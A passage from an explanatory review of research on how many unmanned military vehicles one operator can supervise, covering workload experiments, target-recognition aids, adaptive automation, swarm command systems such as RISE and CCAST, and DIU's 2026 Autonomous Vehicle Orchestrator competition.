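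The percentages are rough because only three people used each aid. The simulation also compressed a strike of several hours into half an hour, which probably made the participants busier than real operators would be. The large share of lost awareness is more convincing, since it did not differ significantly between the four aids. It also suggests a limit that faster software will not easily remove, because shortening the two minutes it takes to help a robot makes no difference when the operator has not noticed a problem.

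### Does fan-out predict anything?

*Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) tested the formulas. Twelve people, mostly students, sent simulated robots into an unfamiliar maze to collect objects. They had two, four, six or eight robots, and eight minutes before the maze "blew up" along with everything still inside. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for examining a robot's sensor images. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

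Larger teams collected more objects, but only up to six robots. Teams of six and eight brought out only about three more objects than teams of two, although some of those objects came from deeper in the maze. They also lost more robots than teams of two or four, because participants misjudged how fast the robots moved or how long a city would take to find, or sent too many robots in near the end. Participants with eight robots could launch all of them, and the screen showed where each one was and flagged those that needed instructions, but they still failed to get some out. Crandall and Cummings put the best team size at between four and six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

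The simple formula did not predict this consistently. Its estimate rose almost in step with the number of robots that participants had during the measurement. People with two robots had spare time and kept correcting routes that looked odd, so the measured neglect times were short. People with eight left their robots alone, so the same software appeared much more independent. Neglect time therefore depends partly on the operator's habits. Adding waiting time to the formula made its predictions steadier but too low. None of the four methods that Crandall and Cummings compared gave the right range consistently.

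An army could still use fan-out to reject a plan, since a robot that needs two minutes of help every 90 seconds is not ready to share an operator. To choose between four and six robots per operator, the army would have to test soldiers using the interface.

### Twelve missiles or four drones

The highest well-documented number comes from an experiment by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain on Tomahawk cruise missiles that an operator can redirect in flight. Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. They had to choose which missile to send to each new target and also answer messages. New targets arrived every four minutes in the slower condition and every two minutes in the faster one.

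Cummings and colleagues found that operators could manage 8 or 12 missiles, but with 16 their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse and they had no spare time. This happened at both speeds. A later Army review, *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), gives 16 as the number participants could control before their performance declined. Cummings's own accounts put the decline at 16 and call 12 manageable, so 12 is the safer figure. Chen and colleagues add that participants under time pressure often picked a missile that would do instead of looking for the best one.

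One operator can supervise twelve missiles more easily than twelve drones. A Tomahawk keeps itself stable and does not return or land, so the operator decides little beyond where it should go. Air traffic controllers can handle a similar number of aircraft because the pilots on board do the flying.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared this experiment with others and recorded the largest number of vehicles one person effectively controlled in each. The table groups their results by how much the computer did.

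| Vehicles in the simulation | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones without extra aids | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| Drones with an autopilot for navigation | Computer, with approval | Operator | 2 |
| Drones with automatic alerts | Operator | Computer, with approval | 2 |
| Drones in three further studies | Computer, with approval or, in one study, sometimes a veto | Computer offers options or acts with approval | 4 to 5 |
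| Munitions that search a wide area | Computer alone | Computer, with approval or a veto | 8 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Computer alone | Computer, with approval | 12 |

In every study in the table, including the first row, the computer kept the vehicle stable, so nobody was flying by hand. The number of vehicles per operator rises as the computer also takes over navigation and more of the mission.

The trend is plausible but only loosely supported. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the levels of automation afterwards, to studies that were not designed to answer this question, some of them Cummings's own. Most of the studies also relied on expert observation, without a common measure, to judge whether performance was acceptable, so "effectively controlled" may mean different things in different rows. Each drone study used only one kind of vehicle, whereas FCS was meant to mix drones with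 ground robots.

The largest number of vehicles a person can manage is also not necessarily the best number to assign. In one of the studies, Cummings and colleagues estimated performance using measures that included fuel use, missed targets and delays caused by the operator. Performance was best with two to four armed drones and fell significantly beyond about five. An air force that assigned each operator the maximum would have to accept some missed targets.

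These experiments are old, and vehicles have become much better at operating without help. Longer neglect times should raise the totals, so the table is not a limit on how many vehicles an operator could supervise in 2026. It is less clear that better autonomy would reduce the waits caused by lost awareness. Operators have more time to lose track of a vehicle that rarely needs help, and boredom, like overload, can reduce awareness.

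### A gunner with a robot

The operators in these experiments had little to do except supervise vehicles, but under FCS plans, a soldier would have to run a robot on top of another job. A platoon in the FCS tank company would have three manned vehicles, each with a commander, a gunner and a driver, and one Armed Robotic Vehicle with no operator of its own. In an Army computer model of the crew's workload, the gunner was overloaded least often and so seemed the best choice to run the robot, but in some runs the simulated gunner stopped looking for targets to deal with it.

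Joyner (2006), in *The Effects On Operator Performance And Workload When Gunnery And Robotic Control*, tested this with 20 students, who sat at a gunner's station beside a robot control screen. Their main task was to find targets around their own moving vehicle. Each scenario lasted about 15 minutes and had 20 possible targets, half hostile and half neutral. About every 33 seconds, the students also had to answer a question they heard, which simulated talking with the crew. Sometimes they had no robot. At other times they watched a robot's video, supervised a robot that drove itself and stopped to scan for targets, or drove the robot by hand.

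| Task with the robot | Targets found near the gunner's own vehicle, out of 20 | Workload, as participants rated it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 22.4 |
| Watching its video | 12.2 | 29.1 |
| Supervising it | 10.0 | 35.5 |
| Driving it | 9.3 | 43.0 |

Gunners who drove the robot found almost a third fewer targets around their own vehicle than gunners without one. Supervising a robot that drove itself felt easier, but gunners who did so found less than one more target than those who drove, so the automation freed very little of their attention. Even watching the video seemed to reduce the number of targets gunners found, though that difference was small enough to be chance.

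Participants also found fewer of the robot's targets when they had to act as gunners, 67.5 percent compared with 80 percent for those who only supervised the robot. Gunners who drove the robot by hand spotted 52 percent of the targets along its route, while those who supervised it spotted 35 percent. Barnes, Jentsch and colleagues (2008) explain in *Five Things You Should Know About Soldier Robot Teaming* that driving forced people to look at the robot's surroundings. They considered the trade-off unacceptable because the gunner then missed threats close to the crew.

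Joyner's participants were students with about two hours of training on the first day, and experienced gunners might have done better. Participants who scored well on a test of spatial orientation found 10.4 nearby targets while driving the robot, compared with 8.1 for those who scored poorly. Even so, the result is a serious problem for the FCS plan, in which light vehicles were supposed to survive by detecting the enemy first. The robot extended the crew's view but made the gunner worse at spotting nearby targets. Software that cued gunners to possible targets later recovered much of the loss.

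Giving the operator more robots did not help. In a related experiment that Barnes and colleagues describe, participants could use a drone, a ground robot that drove itself and a ground robot that they drove by hand. Those who had all three had a nominal span of control of three, but they mostly relied on one vehicle and ignored the different viewpoints that the others offered. They chose the drone three times as often as the self-driving ground robot, although people given only one of these two found targets equally well with either.

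### Two operators

A second operator can help when one person cannot properly watch several robots. Researchers at the University of Central Florida ran seven simulation studies of reconnaissance in an Iraqi city, using drones and robots modelled on the Armed Robotic Vehicle. Barnes and colleagues report that, in the most extreme cases, pairs of operators outperformed single operators by nearly 200 percent. Taken literally, that is nearly three times the performance, or about one and a half times as much per person. The advantage showed especially under difficult conditions, so an easy patrol might not justify the second soldier.

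Performance depended heavily on how the two operators worked together. They did better when they could see the pictures from each other's vehicles than when they could only exchange text. But when they could also hand over control of their cameras and other sensors, performance fell and workload rose. In the worst conditions, these pairs did no better than pairs with text alone.

Barnes and colleagues suggest that operators had trouble with the unfamiliar viewpoint. An operator used to seeing walls and doorways through a ground robot's camera sees the same street as roofs and shadows through a drone's camera. Brief training on how the two views relate improved performance.

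This finding matters for sensor sharing under network-centric doctrine. STANAG 4586 lets a borrowing platoon receive a drone's pictures at level 2 and aim its camera at level 3. In these studies, sharing the pictures helped but sharing the controls hurt, although an engineer would naturally expect level 3 to be more useful. A platoon that wants another look at a bridge may get it sooner by asking the drone's operator, who already knows where the camera is pointing.

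## Dividing tasks and decisions between operator and machine

When a platoon asks a drone's operator to move the camera, the platoon and the operator share the work of running the vehicle. The vehicle's computer can also take over individual tasks. A manufacturer that calls a reconnaissance vehicle "autonomous" may mean only that it steers itself. A person or a computer must also plan its route, point its sensors, recognise what they pick up and, if the vehicle carries a weapon, decide whether to fire.

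The table shows one plausible division of these jobs for an armed scout vehicle like those in FCS. The middle column uses the nested control loops from *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. The innermost loop keeps the vehicle under control, one further out handles navigation, and the outermost handles the mission.

| Job | Loop | What the computer does | What the operator does |
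|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Motion | Follows the route and corrects drift | Drives only if the vehicle gets stuck |
| Route planning | Navigation | Proposes a route around known threats | Approves or changes the route |
| Sensor pointing | Mission | Sweeps an assigned area | Chooses the area and takes over for a closer look |
| Target recognition | Mission | Marks possible targets | Decides what each one is |
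| Weapon release | Mission | Aims the weapon | Gives the order to fire |

Some weapons in service automate certain stages of a task more than others. The Army's THAAD system, which intercepts ballistic missiles, automates much of the work of gathering information, analysing it and selecting a response, but a person controls how the response is carried out, according to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*.

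### Why operators give up steering first

Operators usually give up the inner loops first and the decision to fire last, if at all. One reason is delay. Suppose a ground robot drives at 40 kilometres per hour, the speed the Army wanted from its follower robots. Its video takes half a second to reach the operator, and the steering command takes another half second to return. The robot travels about 11 metres between a ditch appearing on camera and the wheels responding, not counting the operator's reaction time. A one-second delay in changing the route does much less harm. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, summarised the work of a NATO group from seven countries, which warned that transmission delays can make manual control of the inner loops impossible.

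Steering also takes constant attention, so automating it frees the operator for other tasks. In a drone experiment by Dixon and colleagues, reviewed by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, audible alerts improved performance only on the tasks they concerned, while automating a job such as navigation also improved performance on unrelated tasks.

Steering is also easier to specify than the decision to fire. A computer can measure how far a vehicle is from its route, but it has no instrument for telling whether a man on a roof is a lookout or a homeowner. In 2007 Cummings, Bruni and colleagues thought that automation generally could not do the reasoning in the mission loop, but software has improved a great deal since then, which weakens that argument. Draper and colleagues gave another reason for leaving the decision to fire with a person, one that does not depend on the quality of the software.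 People can delegate some responsibility to a machine, but they keep the authority and remain accountable for delegating it.

Pilots encountered the danger of giving up inner-loop control before robot operators did. In 1985 an engine on a Boeing 747 gradually lost power at 41,000 feet. The autopilot compensated, so the crew did not realise how serious the problem was. When the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before the pilots regained control. Barnett and Holmquist cited the case in *Human Sergeants, Robot Soldiers*, while FCS was still a concept, to warn that soldiers using it might have similar trouble.

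A ground robot's automatic steering could easily mask a fault in the same way. If one track begins to slip, the steering computer can adjust the power to keep the robot on course, and the map will show nothing unusual. To reveal the problem, the screen would have to show how much the computer was correcting the power. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues include a separate loop for monitoring the vehicle's health, but expect a busy operator to treat it as a distant, secondary task. Detecting the fault can therefore depend on the task that gets the least attention.

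### Telling the gunner where to look

Studies of target recognition provide some of the best measurements of how automating one job affects the others. In Jessie Chen and Joyner's experiment, gunners who also had to drive a robot missed more of the targets around their own vehicle. Chen and Peter Terrence then ran a similar experiment with aided target recognition, software that marks possible targets for a person to check.

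In Chen's *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, each of the 20 students wore an elastic belt with eight small vibrators spaced evenly around the waist to help find targets. When a hostile target appeared, the vibrator on that side buzzed, narrowing the search to about an eighth of the horizon. As the student turned the turret, the buzzing moved around the body, and when it reached the vibrator above the navel, the target was in view. In some runs, a small diagram on the gunner's screen gave the same directions.

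Barnes and colleagues report that correct identifications rose from 52 to 84 percent. For most students the belt alone worked as well as the belt with the diagram. The students also did better at running the robot and answering radio questions, and they rated their workload lower. Students with poor spatial ability gained the most, and with the aid they scored about as well as the others.

However, the belt signalled only hostile targets and was always right, which no real system could be. The students had to find neutral targets without help, and they found significantly fewer of these when they had the aid (Chen and Terrence, 2008, *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*). They probably looked at the gunner's screen less when the belt was quiet. In a real street, the neutral figures might be civilians, and a gunner who overlooks them may fire without knowing they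 are there.

The belt was also a partial test of Morrison and colleagues' 2003 proposal that soldiers in combat should receive more information through touch. When both the belt and the diagram were available, 65 percent of the students relied mainly on the belt and 15 percent mainly on the diagram. In a separate Army field study, people riding in a Humvee over gravel and rough ground felt similar signals clearly despite the jolts. Participants in both studies were seated, so the results are weaker evidence about soldiers on foot.

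### Misses and false alarms

Recognition software makes mistakes, and its designers can partly choose which kind. The software typically scores each shape by how closely it resembles a target and marks every shape that scores above some threshold. With a lower threshold, the software catches more real targets but also marks more rocks and cows.

In a second experiment, Chen and Terrence tested two versions of an aid that was only 60 percent reliable. One mostly raised false alarms and the other mostly missed targets. Neither was worse on average, but the effect of each depended on how participants had answered a questionnaire about their ability to focus and shift their attention.

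Participants who were confident in their attention did worse with the aid that gave false alarms, apparently because they stopped acting on its alerts, including the correct ones. They did better with the aid that missed targets because they kept searching for themselves. Less confident participants showed the opposite pattern. They responded to the alerts, which helped when an alert was correct, but they took silence to mean that nothing was there and so overlooked the targets that the aid had missed. These results held in both the gunner's task and the robot task.

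No single threshold will therefore suit every gunner. Barnes and colleagues concluded that the Army should tailor aids and training to the person, and perhaps select operators for these abilities. The questionnaire alone would be a poor way to do that, because it measures how well people think they control their attention, and Chen had found only a weak relationship between its scores and how well people handled several tasks at once.

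It may also be better to leave out an aid that is right only 60 percent of the time. Wickens and Dixon combined the results of earlier studies and found that an aid less than about 70 percent reliable was worse than none.

### Facts or recommendations

The belt only indicated where gunners should look. Aids that recommend a decision seem to do more damage when they are wrong.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and choose a friendly unit to attack it. One aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distances between units. Three others made recommendations: one ranked every pairing, one showed the best three, and one showed only the best. The recommendations were right either 80 or 60 percent of the time.

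When the aids were right, participants chose more accurately, and the recommendations helped more than the list of facts. They also saved time. When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with any of the three kinds of recommendation, but not with the list of facts. Someone who has to compare the distances will probably notice an odd one, while someone who sees only the best pairing may have nothing to compare it with.

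A little algebra shows when a recommendation is worth having. Suppose it is right with probability *r*, raises accuracy by *g* when it is right and lowers accuracy by *l* when it is wrong. It improves accuracy on average only if

*r* × *g* > (1 − *r*) × *l*

At 80 percent reliability, an aid is worth using as long as the loss from wrong advice is no more than four times the gain from right advice. At 60 percent, the limit is one and a half times. But Rovira and colleagues found that wrong advice did more harm at 80 percent reliability than at 60, because people relied more on an aid that was rarely wrong. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to choosing targets, since one attack on the wrong unit may do far more harm than several missed opportunities.

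Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo proposed that computers could do nearly all the work of gathering and analysing information, but that designers should automate decisions only moderately unless they could guarantee perfect reliability. In practice, analysis and decision are hard to separate. Cummings and colleagues compared two missile-planning displays that both left the choice of missile to the user. The graphical one hid details that people needed, so its designers influenced the choice by deciding what to leave off the screen.

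A display could show a short list first and let the user open the figures behind each option. This would probably overload people less than the detailed tables did, but a user in a hurry might never open the figures. The preliminary trials did not compare such a display with the other two, and Cummings and colleagues report users' opinions of the displays but no scores.

### Automation that comes and goes

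Fixed automation often helps at the wrong time. An airliner's flight computer helps the pilots most while they are cruising and have little to do. If air traffic control changes the runway just before landing, the pilots have to reprogram the computer during the busiest minutes of the flight. Adaptive automation is meant to avoid this by taking over tasks when the operator is overloaded and returning them later.

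The designer first has to decide what the system will measure. The table lists the main possibilities, and some systems combine several of them.

| What the system measures | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Events | An aircraft starts an attack run and its defences switch on | The designer has to foresee the event |
| The operator's performance | The operator misses changes on a map | It takes time to collect enough evidence |
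| The operator's body | Heart rate or brain waves suggest overload | The signals are noisy and differ between people |
| A model of the operator | The model predicts overload as several drones approach their targets | Good models are expensive and may not fit a particular person |

Hilburn and colleagues tested event-triggered automation with military air traffic controllers. Software for planning aircraft descents either ran all the time or came on only when traffic was heavy. Pupil and heart rate measurements indicated that the controllers had less workload when it came on only in heavy traffic.

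Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo outlined a similar comparison for a person supervising a drone and a ground robot. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) gave the full results. Sixteen young adults ran five-minute simulated reconnaissance missions. The drone flew over 20 possible targets, and participants had six seconds to identify each one. The ground robot stopped seven times, and they had to look at its picture and tell it to continue or find another way. They also had to answer radio calls and press the space bar whenever they noticed an icon on the map jump to a new position.

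The adaptive version worked in four steps:

1. The software counted how many of the first four jumps the participant noticed.
2. Halfway through the mission, it compared the count with a threshold of 50 percent. Anyone who had noticed none or only one was below it.
3. For those participants, a message announced that help was available, and the software began to identify the drone's targets. They still had to follow the results, because they would be asked about enemy positions and had to recommend a path for a platoon at the end.
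4. The help stayed on until the mission ended, so the software never handed the task back.

In the static version, the same help came on for everyone at the halfway point, while in the manual version it never came on. The percentages in the table are for the second half of the mission.

| | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
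| Workload, as participants rated it out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation clearly helped. The adaptive version did better than the static one on map changes and workload, and participants responded to radio calls faster with it (1.27 seconds compared with 1.48). The difference in their answers to questions was small enough to be chance.

It is less clear that adapting to the operator caused the improvement. The 16 participants each completed four adaptive missions, and the help came on in 60 of the 64. It came on at the same moment as in the static missions, so the two conditions were almost identical. Yet participants noticed about a third more changes in the adaptive missions, and leaving out the people who had not needed help did not change the statistical results. Parasuraman and colleagues credit the method's sensitivity to individual operators, but this can explain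 little of the difference if nearly everyone received the same help.

Five experiments reported by Barnes and colleagues also provide generally consistent evidence for adaptive automation. But this comparison is much stronger evidence that automatically identifying the drone's targets helps an overloaded operator than that the software needs to choose when to do so.

Four map changes are also very few on which to judge someone. A participant who notices half of all changes in the long run will notice none or only one of a given four with a probability of

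(1 + 4)/2⁴ = 5/16 ≈ 31 percent

The software would therefore quite often classify an adequate operator as overloaded. More changes would make the measurement more reliable but slower, and it already took two and a half minutes in this experiment.

### Handing a task back

The experiment did not test the hardest step, which is deciding when to switch the help off. Using the same 50 percent threshold for this would work badly. The average participant noticed 57.8 percent of changes with the help and 22.6 percent without it, so the help would raise the participant's score above the threshold and the software would then withdraw the help. The score would fall and the help would return. A thermostat avoids this cycle by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. An adaptive system would need a similar gap between thresholds, and perhaps a minimum time between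 switches.

The operator also has to be ready to take the task back. Barnett and Holmquist report that pilots often had to work out how much of a task the automation had completed before they could finish it by hand. They did this with little difficulty on routine flights but made numerous errors in abnormal conditions, when they most needed to take over. For handovers between two people, Draper and colleagues advised that the person taking control should understand the situation at least as well as the person giving it up. An operator who has just been too busy to watch the drone will rarely meet that standard. Draper and colleagues also recommended that the software do the task in much the same way as the operator would, which should help because the half-finished work will then look familiar.

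Body measurements could detect overload much sooner than a count of missed map changes. Wilson and Russell used a neural network trained on 43 such measurements to classify operators' mental states in real time with more than 85 percent accuracy. At 85 percent accuracy, a system that checked the operator every ten seconds would be wrong 54 times an hour. Pupils react to light as well as to mental effort, and brain-wave readings of the time could measure general alertness but not finer differences in mental load. Cummings and colleagues concluded in the mid-2000s that the technology was not ready for operational use. Sensors and the software that interprets their readings have improved since, but taking these measurements in a moving vehicle is still difficult.

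Even a good measurement of workload would not be enough to decide when to act on it. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* explains that workload rises when a task becomes more demanding, but also when the operator's capacity falls, for example through fatigue. A trigger set for a rested operator may therefore come too late for one who has been awake all night.

In 1994, Charles Billings and David Woods raised a different objection, that operators may not be able to predict what an adaptive system will do next. Airline pilots had already faced this problem with automation that changed modes according to rules they did not understand, and many came to distrust it. The alternative is adaptable automation, in which the operator decides when the computer takes over. This removes most of the surprise but gives an overloaded operator another decision to make.

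Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggested several compromises. Operators could decide before a mission which tasks the computer may take over and under what conditions, as pilots could with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an adaptive aid for Army helicopters. During the mission, the system could ask permission or announce that it would take over unless the operator objected. Only responses that protect the crew would start without permission. Setting the conditions in advance seems best for an operator who may soon be too busy to answer a question, but it works only for situations someone has anticipated.

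Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. The helicopter aid is a partial exception because it passed flight tests as well as simulator trials, but it was built for a pilot on board a single aircraft. Soldiers under fire have more urgent work than pressing a space bar when an icon moves, and they might reasonably resent a task that exists only to test them. A practical system could instead measure something they already do, such as how quickly they answer the radio.

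### Showing the machine's reasons

To correct a vehicle's decision or take over from it, an operator first has to find out what the vehicle is doing and why. Draper and colleagues recommended that screens show the automation's current status and plans. They also wanted the operator to be able to see the reasons for any recommendation the automation makes and to assess the situation independently of it.

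Suppose the scout vehicle turns off its planned road. A basic screen shows the new route. A better one also shows where the route rejoins the road and explains that the vehicle is avoiding a bridge its software estimates to be too weak. An operator who knows that a heavier truck crossed the bridge an hour ago can then overrule the software. Without the reason, the operator would have to accept the detour or investigate it.

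For target recognition, the screen could show the original image beside the software's label and a measure of confidence. Bright marks for likely targets and faint ones for doubtful shapes would let each gunner choose a threshold. This might suit the people in Chen and Terrence's experiment who failed in opposite ways, though the experiment did not test this. The confidence figures would have to be accurate. About six in ten of the shapes marked as 60 percent likely to be targets should turn out to be targets, and software that is accurate in one kind of terrain may not be in another.

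Rovira and colleagues' experiment gives some indirect support for showing reasons. Participants who saw the facts and had to weigh them were not misled by the aid's mistakes in the same way as those given recommendations. But the experiment did not test explanations, and a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer could make people trust it more. A display should therefore make the evidence easy to check, not just describe it.

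Explanations also take time to read. In the earlier example of robots that need two minutes of help every 30 minutes, one extra minute of reading would reduce the calculated fan-out from sixteen vehicles to eleven. The extra minute may be worthwhile before firing a weapon but not before a small detour. Cook and Smallman, in *Human-centered command and control*, expected supervisors to move from monitoring vehicles and sensors to monitoring the goals and progress of whole missions. For such a supervisor, the most useful explanation of a detour may be that the vehicle will arrive ten minutes late.

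The way an interface displays explanations can also affect what the operator notices. In a preliminary experiment with the drone and ground robot, Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants noticed about 35 percent of map changes while working with the drone, but only 13 percent when the change coincided with a flashing request for help from the ground robot. If the screen flashed with every explanation, the operator could easily miss an enemy unit moving on the map.

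## Giving orders to groups of vehicles

If supervisors are to follow whole missions, as Cook and Smallman expected, they also need a way to give orders at that level. An operator who gives every robot its own route has about twice as much work when the number of robots doubles. The work can grow faster than that when the robots have to cooperate closely. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, give the example of two robots pushing a box by its corners, where the operator has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight.

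The operator gives a group of vehicles a single goal, such as searching a village, and orchestration software divides it into coordinated tasks for the individual vehicles. In principle, giving an order to fifty vehicles takes the operator no more effort than giving one to five.

Taranta and colleagues built such a system, called RISE, at the defence company Northrop Grumman. It was one of the two main systems in OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme that tested swarms of small air and ground robots at military training sites. In the last trial, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one operator used RISE to control 174 vehicles at once.

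### From a sketch to a search

To search part of a town and report any vehicles there, an operator using RISE outlines the area on a map and draws a circle, the gesture for an "overhead scan". Clicking the icon that appears opens a small window with settings for the drones' height, the distance between waypoints (10 metres by default) and the number of drones (five by default). The drones do not fly until the operator issues the order.

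| Stage | What the software does | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Recognises the gesture, checks the settings and picks the outlined area nearest the icon | Check the icon, move it or change the settings before issuing the order |
| Division into tasks | Splits the search into jobs for single drones | Open the icon to see the jobs and waypoints |
| Assignment | Asks vehicles to bid for the jobs and chooses among them | Limit the order to selected vehicles |
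| Route conflicts | Plans paths around known obstacles | Draw no-go zones and preferred routes |
| Execution | Turns the icon blue while the search runs, then green for success or red for failure | Scribble over the icon to cancel, or land every drone through a separate emergency channel |
| Reporting | Places detected objects on the map | Watch a drone's video or order a closer look |

The gesture software recognises about 95 percent of drawn gestures when it has two examples of each to compare. In one run at Fort Campbell, the operator needed nine commands to send out all the available vehicles. At that accuracy, the chance of at least one misread gesture is

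1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37 percent

If the software misreads a command, the operator loses only a few seconds, because the icon shows which command it recognised before anything moves. The rule that picks the nearest area is riskier, because the icon can be correct while the drones search a neighbouring block.

The default settings also determine how the vehicles search unless the operator changes them. Suppose the area measures 300 by 200 metres and the software spreads the waypoints over a square grid. A 10-metre spacing gives 600 waypoints, or 120 for each of five drones. A 20-metre spacing gives only 150, or 30 each, so each drone flies about half as far and finishes in half the time, but is more likely to miss a car under a tree. If the default is 10 metres, an operator who leaves it alone has chosen the slower and more thorough search, perhaps without thinking about it.

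When the software requests bids for a job, each vehicle bids according to its distance from the job, its battery and its condition. Taranta and colleagues ran this auction from one central program because doing so made clear which vehicles would take the work and kept radio traffic down, but nobody can command the swarm if that program fails.

The software can plan only around obstacles that are in its model of the site. The model of Fort Campbell lacked some of the trees, so the operator had to draw no-go zones around them by hand. The vehicles can also get in one another's way. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports that a mass launch in CCAST, the other main OFFSET system, typically left many vehicles blocked. Each blocked vehicle tried to find its own way out. If it stayed stuck, the commander could "nudge" it, which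 made a drone climb a little and plan a new path. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) reports that the CCAST team also tried to prevent the jams by analysing congestion before the final trial and adjusting the limits on how the swarm deployed.

RISE's map also shows how recently the swarm's cameras covered each place. Areas no camera has covered are dark. An area appears in full colour when a camera passes over it, then fades to magenta over twenty minutes. The operator can therefore tell an empty street from an unsearched one, which a list of detected vehicles would not allow. But the OFFSET robots mostly searched for printed markers that stood for people, bombs and other objects. Software reads such markers easily, so the trials are weak evidence about finding real vehicles.

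If a vehicle sends no status message for seven seconds, RISE marks it as out of contact by turning its name orange. Orange also marks a vehicle that the enemy has disabled, so the operator has to look further to find out whether a drone is behind a building or out of action.

### Plays, areas and sentences

RISE's overhead scan resembles what Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman called a play. They compared delegating to automation with calling a play in a team sport. The players already know the basic pattern, so the caller names it and adjusts only the details that matter. This is a form of adaptable automation because the operator decides each time how much to delegate.

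In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, the robotics researcher Julie Adams compared CCAST's commander to a quarterback, who adjusts a play to the weather and the other team's defence. The commander could name individual vehicles for a play, name a group or let the software choose. Naming individual vehicles gave the most control but took the longest. For a routine job such as searching the outside of a building, the commander could select the building on a virtual model of the town and start the search at once.

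Plays are predictable, but somebody has to write them before the mission. If no play fits the situation, the operator has to combine several or direct vehicles one by one. RISE's designers built a tool that cut the time to write a new play from weeks to hours, which is fast enough for the next day's mission but too slow to help an operator during one.

In another design, the operator specifies only areas and priorities. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) describes a version from an earlier OFFSET trial. The user wore a virtual-reality headset and marked regions of interest on a tablet. Each drone then continually adjusted its movements so that the swarm's time in each place came closer to matching the user's priorities. If one region had three times the priority of another, 60 drone-minutes of flying time would ideally be split into 45 in the first and 15 in the second.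 The drones coordinated among themselves, so the user did not have to watch each one.

Assigning drones to an area suits a long search, particularly if some break down, because the others can spread out again without a new command. It works less well when the sequence of events matters, for example when the drones must check a roof before a ground robot enters the street below. The designers hoped this approach would reduce mental load, but they had not yet tested it. RISE and CCAST combined areas with plays by letting operators attach plays to the areas they drew.

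Language models offer a third way to give orders. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* imagines a naval watch officer telling a group of vehicles to maintain surveillance and report contacts. Anyone can say this without learning gestures or menus, but spoken orders leave out details. In "search this area and report vehicles", "this area" needs a boundary, "vehicles" may or may not include parked civilian cars, and "report" could mean sending one message or following each vehicle until further notice. A play has a setting for each of these. A language model has to prompt the operator for these details or fill them in itself, and a filled-in detail is harder to notice than an empty box on a form. The safest design probably turns the sentence into something like a play and shows it on the map before any vehicle moves.

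*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) combines a language model with temporal logic, a formal notation for conditions such as "visit A before B" or "never enter C". Ordinary software can check a plan against these conditions, but a wrong plan can still pass if the model misunderstood the order when it wrote the conditions. The system sensibly also lets a person verify the result.

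In an experiment, eighteen volunteers used the system while wearing sensors for heart rate and sweating. Their readings stayed fairly steady when the robots could carry out a task at once, but rose when something the task required was missing and the volunteers had to send robots to look for alternatives. Volunteers were also under more pressure when a plan failed and they had to go back to the language model. Plain language seems to make giving orders easy, but recovering from a failed order is still difficult.

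### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, launched a competition with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for software to command groups of unmanned vehicles. DIU (2026) described the software, called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, as a technology layer that would translate a commander's intent from voice, text or touch into instructions for machines of any make. The prizes total up to $100 million. Companies compete in increasingly difficult "sprints", and those that fail one drop out. Defense One (2026) saw the competition as a sign that the military was looking beyond buying robots in bulk to the larger problem of commanding mixed groups of them.

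Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted people to state effects, limits, timing and priorities instead of "clicking through menus". He also wanted them always to understand what the system was doing and why. These goals can conflict, since menus are slow partly because operators have to specify details in them. One sample order in the guidance to companies tells vehicles to hold position and save their batteries unless a threat crosses a certain line. The software has to work out what counts as a threat and what to do if one appears.

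Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) rated voice control as probably the project's biggest challenge. Soldiers in combat want to keep their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings, as the drivers at Fort Dix found in 2008, but battlefields are loud. The company Primordial says it has field-tested voice-operated drones for Army special operators.

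The guidance also requires the software to keep working when the radio link comes and goes, and to show operators how good their link is, "preventing false assumptions of control". This is one of the most useful requirements in the competition, because a map can easily keep showing a drone where it last reported, with a "stop" button that still looks usable, long after the drone has flown out of range.

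On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the programme. The version in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) gave no figures and said the results would become public when the competition ends. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether each one reduced the operator's workload.

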